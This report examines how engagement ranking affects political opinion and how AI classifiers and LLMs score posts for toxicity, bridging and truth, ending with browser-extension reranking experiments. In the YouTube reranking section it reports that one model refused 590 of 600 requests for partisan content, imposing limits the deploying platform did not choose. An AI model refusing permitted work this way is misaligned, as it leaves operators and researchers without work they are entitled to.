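The dispute also revived questions about the academics' independence. Michael Wagner, the outside scholar who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous and transparent but said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a later critique of such collaborations, objects to academics relying on a platform's own classifiers, which makes findings hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues, for instance, used an internal Facebook classifier to decide which sources counted as like-minded.

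Bagchi and colleagues' criticism is partly encouraging for AI curation because, if they are right, Meta reduced the reach of untrustworthy news within days by changing its ranking. They suggest keeping such measures in place outside elections, but some Facebook employees said the company dropped them to protect its growth.

### Switching the algorithm on

The Meta experiments switched off engagement ranking for people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching it on. The researchers didn't need X's help because the platform let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". About a quarter of the people they recruited were already using the chronological feed.

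In the summer of 2023 the researchers randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey. The researchers measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759, who had started on the algorithmic feed.

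Switching the algorithm on moved some opinions to the right. Issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, made up 42.5% of the priorities of people who switched to the algorithm and 37.8% for those who stayed on the chronological feed, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. People who switched were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. These estimates are imprecise, and the true gap in priorities could plausibly be between 0.7 and 8.7 points.

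Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, the first two measures changed by about one point each, in opposite directions, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

The likely explanation is the accounts that people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts from political activists, but 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the accounts they already followed, so they still saw those accounts' posts in the chronological feed.

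Gauthier and colleagues examined what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the experiment. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm for the seven weeks contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. No such difference existed before the experiment. If the people who switched had then gone back to the chronological feed, some of the algorithm's influence would have remained.

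This could explain the null results on Facebook, where participants had been following accounts for years before the algorithm was switched off. But the evidence for the mechanism is more limited than that for the change in opinions, because only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond. The result did not change when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

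Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each side (affective polarization). X's algorithm did change views on certain issues, mostly among Republicans and independents. The direction of that effect may be specific to X in 2023, since another platform's algorithm might favour the left or amplify both sides.

### What engagement ranking amplifies

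In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to find out what an engagement algorithm adds to posts from the accounts people follow. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's algorithmic feed and the ten newest from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

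Milli and colleagues found that the tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan than the newest tweets and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 SD. The people who wrote them also seemed angrier, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD for political tweets alone. Reading the algorithm's political tweets left people feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). These were reactions to single tweets and may not have lasted.

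Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed (by 0.18 SD). The algorithm was therefore showing people political tweets that held their attention but that they would rather not have seen.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest how this happens. They used an LLM to label the values, such as tradition or caring for others, expressed in the feeds of 715 Americans on X. People tended to follow accounts that shared their stated values, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts expressing values they ranked lower. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, probably because people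 often reply to argue. X weights replies heavily, so a Democrat who keeps arguing with conservative posts may be shown more of them. This part of the explanation is untested and rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

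Partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because people saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore be more pleasant to read, but it could also be more of an echo chamber, which is a serious drawback.

In a simulation, Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets with the same score by favouring those less hostile to the other side, instead of choosing at random. This small correction greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and nobody used the resulting feed, so its effects on real users are unknown.

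### How much the null results can rule out

The Meta experiments make it unlikely that three months without engagement ranking would greatly reduce polarization among Facebook users, but they are less informative about small effects. On X, switching the algorithm on moved the broader measures of political opinion by 0.08 to 0.12 SD. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more, so they could have missed an effect of that size.

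Like other trials that change only some readers' feeds, the experiments also could not detect any effect of engagement ranking on what people post. Participants' friends kept the usual algorithm. If the algorithm encouraged those friends to write or reshare angry posts, participants' chronological feeds would still include them.

Leaving a platform is a more drastic change than switching to a chronological feed, because people also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. It has had some political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. A similar experiment in 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the result fell short of the researchers' own threshold for significance.

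A chronological feed also doesn't show what better ranking could achieve. It favors frequent posters, since an account that posts forty times a day gets forty times as much space as one that posts once. It also removes whatever protection the algorithm provided against untrustworthy sources. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argued that a later experiment, which reranked posts instead, directly challenges the findings of Guess and colleagues. But both results could be right, because removing an algorithm is a different change from replacing it with a better one.

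Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment run around the 2024 US presidential election. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third favoured constructive posts while downranking toxic posts and people who post very frequently.

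Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. The redesigned feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed and gave them a more accurate sense of how inappropriate others found such posts. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. But the chronological feed also showed people less contentious content than the engagement feed, so part of the benefit may come simply from dropping engagement ranking.

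## How can AI score a post for something other than engagement?

Platforms can easily measure engagement because they record every click, like and share, but they have no such record of whether a post was compassionate or true, or made someone think better of their opponents. To favour constructive posts, as the redesigned Bluesky feed did, a platform has to estimate those qualities from a post's wording or from who approves of it. It can train a classifier on human labels, or give an LLM a written definition of the quality and ask it to rate posts. Both methods are more accurate for tone than for truth, and both produce many false alarms when the content they are meant to detect is rare.

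### Toxicity scores

For almost a decade the standard tool has been Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Under the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of the conversation. The method has four steps:

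1. People read comments and mark the toxic ones. According to an early report by Nieman Lab, Jigsaw started with hundreds of thousands of labelled comments.
2. A model learns from the labels. It can then score new text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic, as Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, explains.
3. The model scores each new comment. The score should predict the share of readers who would call the comment toxic, so 0.8 should mean eight readers in ten.
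4. The website chooses a threshold, such as 0.7, and hides comments that score above it or sends them to a moderator. A feed can instead use the score as a penalty, with no threshold, as in the invented example of the news explainer and the insult.

A comment that Perspective scores 0.8 is probably ruder than one it scores 0.4, but we can't assume that eight readers in ten would object to it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw scaled the scores using a collection of comments, half of them toxic, which is unlike any real platform. The raters' instructions also differed from the public definition of toxicity, because they let raters mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away. And the model scores each comment without information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before.

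Ratings also depend on which readers a company asks. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. An average over all raters can therefore understate how toxic a comment seems to the people most likely to be its targets.

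### Scores for bridging

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) propose ranking posts directly for bridging, which they define as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, creating space for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A feed with no rude posts could still fail to help political opponents understand each other. Ovadya and Thorburn don't want to eliminate conflict or make everyone believe the same things.

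One way to measure bridging is diverse approval, which checks whether people who usually disagree like the same post. Suppose 60% of left-wing readers and 2% of right-wing readers like one post, while 25% and 20% like another. With equal numbers of readers on each side, the first post gets more likes. But if the platform scores each post by the lower of its two approval rates, the second scores higher, at 20% to the first's 2%. Community Notes uses a more elaborate version of this idea to choose corrections.

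Scoring a post by diverse approval requires reactions from both sides, which a new post doesn't have. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead had an LLM predict whether the average Democrat and the average Republican would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. This method can score new posts, but it replaces real approval with a model's guess about what partisans like.

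The other way is to score the text itself. Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes" to Perspective, along with some attributes that signal the opposite. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, describe how raters labelled comments for six of them:

| Attribute | What raters looked for |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Specific or well-argued points, made without provocation |
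| Curiosity | Questions, or attempts to understand a person or topic better |
| Respect | Courtesy towards views that differ from the writer's |
| Compassion | Concern or support for other people's feelings |
| Alienation | Treating opponents as inferior, less than human or outside society |
| Moral outrage | Anger or disgust at people who break ethical standards |

People do not easily agree on how to rate these qualities. In a first pilot study with online workers, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers rewrote the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. They then hired a small group of American raters for ten weeks, trained them together and met them weekly to discuss hard cases. The group labelled 11,973 comments from news sites and agreed more often than raters normally do. But people who have spent weeks discussing a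 definition may still disagree with ordinary readers.

The two approaches to bridging can favour different posts. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) compared them on comments about how to protect appropriate protests. It found that the comments with the best attribute scores were much longer and more substantial than those that ranked highest for engagement or diverse approval. Many readers would welcome that, but it could also favour people who write well.

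### Giving an LLM a written definition

A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples for each quality it measures, but an LLM can start from a definition. Social scientists have already written careful definitions for their surveys. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned one such survey into scoring instructions. Their objective function, the quantity that an algorithm tries to maximise or minimise, measured how strongly a post promotes anti-democratic attitudes.

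The survey covers eight attitudes: dislike of the other party, a wish to keep away from its supporters, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of other people, biased judgement of politicised facts, and support for partisan violence, undemocratic candidates and undemocratic practices. For each attitude, Jia and colleagues wrote a prompt with a definition and a list of features to check. GPT-4 rated each post from 1 to 3 and gave a reason. The eight ratings add up to between 8 and 24, and a feed can rank posts with high totals lower.

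On 200 posts that the researchers had not used to write the prompts, GPT-4's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with those of human raters, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement on the separate ratings varied. GPT-4 gave the same rating as the humans to 90.5% of posts for dislike of the other party, but to only 56% for politicised facts. For support for undemocratic candidates, it matched them on 97.5% of posts, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.32. This is probably because few posts supported such candidates, so a model could match the humans almost every time by giving nearly every post the lowest rating.

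Agreement on support for undemocratic practices was slightly worse than chance. The instructions may partly explain this. A post gets a 3 only if it supports such practices and also contains partisan name-calling and emotion or exaggeration. A post with name-calling or emotion but no undemocratic content gets a 2. A calm post arguing that a party should ignore an election result fits none of the three ratings. Anyone can read the instructions and find this problem, which is harder with a classifier that learned its rules from training data.

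The survey measures people's own attitudes, while the prompts are used to score whether a post promotes those attitudes. Agreement between the scores and human raters can't show that reading the post changes anyone, so researchers have to test that on users.

Almost any written list can be turned into a scoring prompt. *Beyond Likes* (2025) includes one based on 24 character strengths from psychology, such as curiosity and kindness.

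### Reranking a whole list

Scoring posts one at a time doesn't measure how varied the whole list is. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues instead had an LLM rank 30 videos that YouTube recommended next, using summaries of those videos and of the last ten the person had watched. In one prompt, they asked only for a good match with the person's viewing history. In a second, they also asked for a wider range of topics and political views, and for conspiratorial or extreme videos to be ranked lower.

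The researchers used 9,848 stretches of viewing history from 97 Americans, and their main results cover the right-leaning ones. They calculated how often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video, where 50% would mean no preference.

| Who ordered the list | Match with history only | With social goals added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 24% |

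YouTube's own order scored 48%. With two of the three models, a simple request for personalisation moved such videos up, but adding a few sentences to the prompt moved them down. Those sentences also removed most of the gain in relevance, though the lists still matched people's interests about as well as YouTube's or slightly better.

Ghasemian and colleagues could not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently. In a separate test, the model refused 590 of 600 requests for partisan content. A platform that ranks posts with another company's model may therefore adopt restrictions it did not choose and cannot see.

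Nobody watched these reordered lists, so the study can't show how users would react. It also relied on GPT-4o-mini to label videos as conspiratorial or extreme, and those labels are rough. The model found 88% of the videos that humans labeled this way, but humans agreed with only 62% of its flags. The two main human raters agreed only moderately with each other.

### Why truth is harder to score than tone

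A reader can usually tell from the words alone whether a post is insulting, but checking a claim that unemployment fell last month requires facts that are not in the post. An LLM can compare the claim with what it learned in training or search for evidence, but in the first hours of a news story reliable evidence may not be available. Platforms and researchers therefore often use substitutes that are easier to measure than accuracy.

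The most common substitute for engagement is the reputation of the source. Experts rate news outlets, and each post gets the rating of the outlet it links to. For one of their feeds, Stray and colleagues added stories from 95 news sources that experts had rated as credible. The Meta experiment that cut misinformation from people's feeds also judged sources instead of individual claims. Source ratings can be applied to new stories immediately. But they can't score a post that has no link, and they misjudge a story when a good newspaper makes a mistake or a bad website reports accurately.

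Software can also compare a post with claims that fact-checkers have already judged. This can catch an old rumour that has been reworded, but not one that fact-checkers haven't judged yet. It can also confuse a post that debunks a claim with one that spreads it, because both mention the claim.

A third option is to score a post by how politically mixed its source's audience is. Ghasemian and colleagues cite evidence that sources with mixed audiences tend to be more reliable. Nobody has to rule on any claim, which spares the platform some accusations of bias. But a false story about a celebrity or a miracle diet could easily appeal to both left and right.

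### Rare abuse and false alarms

A classifier can look accurate even when most of its flags are wrong. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 90% of abusive posts and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. The table shows its results for 10,000 posts on two hypothetical platforms.

| Share of posts that are abusive | Abusive posts | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
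|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 700 | 630 | 465 | About 57.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | About 500 | Under 2% |

The classifier is the same in both rows. On the second platform it has so many harmless posts to check that its few mistakes per hundred swamp the abuse. In general:

Share of flags that are right = (catch rate × share abusive) ÷ (catch rate × share abusive + false-alarm rate × share not abusive)

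For half its flags on the second platform to be right, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 harmless posts, instead of one in 20.

Real platforms can be closer to the second row. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own rules. At that rate, only about 5% of the invented classifier's flags would be right.

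This helps explain why classifiers do well in the laboratory and badly outside it. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, tested hate speech detectors on three kinds of material. It measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. The detectors scored 87.2% on short test cases that researchers had written for the purpose, 40% on academic collections of posts, and 9.4% on a representative sample of tweets.

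In the 2026 study, no threshold let a classifier catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. Out of 10,000 tweets, the top 320 would include about 15 hateful ones. That is too few to justify deleting all 320, but they are a good place for human moderators to start. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators reviewing the highest-scoring tweets first. With the number of staff Twitter reported, this would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

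Downranking falls in between. Its mistakes do less harm than wrongful deletions, but in this example a platform would still demote about 300 harmless tweets in order to demote 15 hateful ones. That would be easier to defend if the mistakes affected everyone equally.

### Whose posts do classifiers misread?

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. The services often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate. They wrongly flagged posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and posts that argued against hate. They also missed hate that used sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language. Such language can be plainly racist without containing a slur or naming a group, as in a claim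 that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin.

Training data can produce both kinds of error. If many comments that mention gay people are abusive, a model can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported an older test of Perspective on a polite sentence in which the writer mentioned being a gay man. The sentence's toxicity score was 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, later found that Perspective misread German text in general as more toxic. Other researchers have shown that classifiers wrongly flag African-American English more often than other English.

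AI scoring can miss abuse in some languages. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. In *HateDay*, average precision with the best detector for each language was 23.1% for five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But more training data doesn't guarantee better results. Perspective's average precision was 37.7% in French and 10.1% in English, the language with the most data.

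These errors can hurt the same people in two ways. A gay user who writes in German may lose readers for saying they are gay, while a sarcastic attack on them passes as harmless. A feed that penalizes posts for toxicity would repeat both errors every time it loads.

### Are LLMs better moderators?

In tests on real tweets, LLMs have so far shown little of the hoped-for advantage over older classifiers at reading posts. In *HateDay*, two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, generally did worse than Perspective. The 2026 study tested GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, and found that it had the same trade-off as the older classifiers. It caught a large share of the hate only by flagging a great many harmless tweets.

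GPT-5.1 had no examples to learn from, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which Ghasemian and colleagues used. Many of the misjudged tweets were replies or quotations that made sense only in context, so a model that could also read the surrounding conversation might avoid some of the errors.

Better models will not settle cases on which people disagree. In one part of the 2026 study, at least one of three trained annotators labeled 423 tweets hateful, but all three agreed on only 103 of them. Whatever label a model gives the other 320 will contradict at least one annotator. With an LLM, a platform can change how such tweets are labeled by rewriting the definition of hate in an afternoon instead of collecting new labels, but deciding who writes that definition is harder.

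### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. The company will not help users move to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the *New York Times* comment section.

Researchers also relied heavily on the Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API*, by Hartmann and colleagues, identifies 241 papers that used or studied it. Fifty used it to measure online discussion, and 61 used it to test LLMs. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But Jigsaw did not number the versions, so researchers could not request the old model or always tell when the model had changed.

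After Jigsaw updated its scoring, one team rescored a standard collection of texts for testing LLMs. About 10,000 texts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 others newly counted as toxic, so the total fell by 49%. The team also rescored the output of 37 language models, and their ranking for toxicity changed. A researcher who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score could have concluded that the new model was safer when only the scoring had changed.

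Some developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from their LLMs' training data, and researchers then used Perspective to grade LLMs. If it wrongly flagged text in African-American English, that text disappeared from the training data, and a test based on the same scores would not reveal the loss.

After Perspective shuts down, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check its old scores or produce new ones. This affects some of the best experiments on feeds, since two of the five ranking algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so people can at least compare future tools with Perspective. They also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to raters.

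Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that offers both a fixed version and a clear account of what it measures. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its model name always points to the latest version, so researchers who switch to it could run into the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues recommend versioned models that anyone can download and keep, and they want researchers who use an LLM as a judge to publish its prompt and settings.

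## Can reranking a feed reduce political hostility?

Only an experiment can show whether moving posts that a classifier flags as hostile changes how readers feel about their political opponents. Researchers needed Meta's help to run the 2020 studies, but two teams have since reranked real feeds without the platform's help. Affective polarization fell in both experiments, but only by a point or two on a 100-point scale. Neither team could test what would happen if a whole platform made the change.

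### Changing a feed from the outside

Both teams ran browser-extension experiments, in which consenting users install software that alters their feed. The method works like this:

1. A participant adds the extension to a desktop browser such as Chrome.
2. When the participant opens a feed, the platform sends the browser a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch before anything appears on the screen.
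3. The extension passes the posts to the researchers' server, where AI models score them.
4. The server reorders the batch. In some experiments it also takes posts out or puts new ones in. The browser then displays the result as if it had come straight from the platform.
5. The researchers survey participants before and after. They can also slip short questions into the feed itself, between the posts.

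The control group's posts also go to the server but come back in their original order. The round trip typically takes one to three seconds, and a slow feed might annoy people whatever it contains, so both groups need to have the same delay. In the larger experiment, the researchers phased in the delay over two weeks so that people wouldn't notice a sudden slowdown and uninstall the extension.

A browser extension can rearrange only the posts the platform has already sent, which on X meant about 50 at a time. Researchers have to collect any other posts they want to add. Extensions also don't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Still, they let outsiders test a ranking rule that no platform has agreed to try. An earlier extension, described in ProMarket, hid toxic posts from users in the summer of 2022.

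### A week with less hostility, or more

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested the method on X in July and August 2024. Their 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political.

An LLM checked each political post for the eight antidemocratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had turned into prompts, such as dislike of the other party's supporters or support for partisan violence. The researchers flagged any post that expressed at least four. Before they changed the feeds, about a third of the political posts that people saw were flagged, or roughly one in ten of all the posts they saw.

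After three days of ordinary use, the researchers altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved all flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, they added flagged posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
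|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The estimates of warmth are imprecise. For the group that saw fewer flagged posts, the true effect on the final survey could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which would be an odd coincidence if the posts had no effect. Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so not many of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

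The effect on warmth towards the other party was still detectable in a survey a day after the experiment ended, but the effects on anger and sadness were not. There was no follow-up survey a month later.

Downranking cut exposure to flagged posts by 91%, while the other treatment raised it by only 23%, yet they shifted warmth by about the same amount. Perhaps the added posts had a stronger effect because they all took the participant's side and attacked the other side. The downranked posts would have included attacks on the participant's own party, and removing those may do less to improve a person's view of opponents. The estimates are rough, so the difference in strength could also be due to chance.

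Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything" and that the team was cautious because of concerns about censorship. Anyone who scrolled far enough would have found the downranked posts, but given the fall of 91%, hardly anyone did. For most readers, downranking this strong is close to hiding a post, although the author's followers can still find it and reply.

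A 2024 draft of the paper reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The abstract of the published version omits that claim, so the experiment is weak evidence that a platform could make this change without reducing engagement. The larger experiment measured engagement more thoroughly.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition in which researchers submitted designs for better ranking algorithms and a panel of academics judged them. Stray and colleagues built three of the entries and added two simpler rankers of their own, which used Perspective. Jigsaw helped pay for those two, and some of its staff were co-authors.

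- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by the average of six Perspective scores: reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, personal stories and affinity, which means a reference to shared interests or outlooks.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started from the same average and subtracted penalties for hostile or manipulative language.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that an LLM judged ideologically surprising. One example in its instructions was Texas producing more solar energy than California.
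- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that an LLM expected both the average Democrat and the average Republican to value. The team did not systematically check those predictions.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets, matched to topics the user already saw. News from this source could make up at most 15% of the feed. Half the stories came from moderate outlets and a quarter from each side.

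The second ranker's formula was:

Score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

The manipulation score is the average of scores for fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. For example, two hypothetical posts about immigration might both score 0.6 for bridging because they tell a personal story and argue well. If the first scores 0.2 for manipulation and 0.1 for toxicity, its total is 0.45. If the second also blames immigrants for every crime in town and scores 0.7 for manipulation and 0.5 for toxicity, its total is zero. *Uprank Bridging* would rank the two posts equally.

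The experiment covered Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election and the inauguration. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned each person to the control group or to one ranker, which was used on all three platforms. The main analysis includes 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of roughly 40.

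| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
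| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

An asterisk marks a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect. Two of the five rankers reduced polarization by this standard, but the differences among the five are too small to tell which worked best.

About half of the improvement came from participants becoming slightly cooler towards their own party. They also became slightly warmer towards the other party, by a similar amount, but neither change was detectable on its own. Few people would design a feed to make users cooler towards their own party. The cooling also makes the result harder to compare with Piccardi's two points, which measured only warmth towards the other party.

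Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no detectable change in well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it.

News knowledge did not change on average either, even with *Add News*, which the team had designed to raise it. Across the five rankers, knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among participants who were not Democrats and did not detectably change among Democrats. Stray and colleagues compared many subgroups, so one surprising result is no cause for alarm, but the gap between these two groups was large enough that a future trial should look for it.

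### What it cost in time and enjoyment

Time spent per day fell by 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) on Facebook and 0.2 minutes (12 seconds) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (19 seconds) on X. Because participants spent so little time on these sites at their computers, the changes look larger as percentages, at about 7% less on Facebook and 11% more on X. Across the three platforms together, people spent 11 fewer seconds a day, a drop too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

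Stray and colleagues present these figures as an average for all five rankers, but the figures almost exactly match the separate result for the two Perspective rankers. A simple average of the five results for X gives a gain of about 0.13 minutes, not 0.32. It is therefore safer to credit the gain on X to particular rankers than to prosocial ranking in general, especially since *Diverse Approval* cut time there by half a minute.

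The paper's title promises less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", but Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that use fell on two of the three platforms. Stafford guesses that X was different because its own algorithm may have become so infuriating that people found the new feeds a relief. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post about the results, says the team doesn't know why. At least on X, some of the new feeds gained attention, which is evidence against the common assumption that any departure from a platform's own ranking must reduce it.

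Users' reports of their experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something they considered bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* caused most of the decline. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds. *Challenging Stereotypes* also removed posts that people may have valued, and seeing more news can be depressing.

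This makes *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* the most attractive of the five on present evidence. It reduced polarization about as much as *Add News* without a detectable loss of enjoyment. But Perspective is closing, so a platform that wanted to use this ranker would have to rebuild the scores with another model and test the ranker again.

### How much weight can the results bear?

The effects are tiny. Someone who rated the two parties 40 points apart before the treatment would still rate them more than 38 points apart after it. Piccardi and colleagues equate their effect to about three years of rising polarization in the United States, and Stray and colleagues equate theirs to two and a half. These comparisons make the effects sound bigger than they are, because the national trend built up over decades and has lasted, whereas the teams measured their effects during the treatment or a day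 after it ended.

One reply is that participants had little exposure to the altered feeds. In Piccardi's experiment, people had X open on screen for an average of 44 minutes a day. In the Challenge, they used the three platforms on the altered browser for an average of under nine minutes a day, and could still see the ordinary feed on their phones. Any effect from so little exposure is mildly impressive. Stray and colleagues also cite a review in which other methods of reducing partisan hostility, mostly one-off exercises, moved the thermometer by an average of 5.4 points. But the review raised serious doubts about whether such gains last, and an algorithm can run continuously, while nobody can give a whole country the exercise every day.

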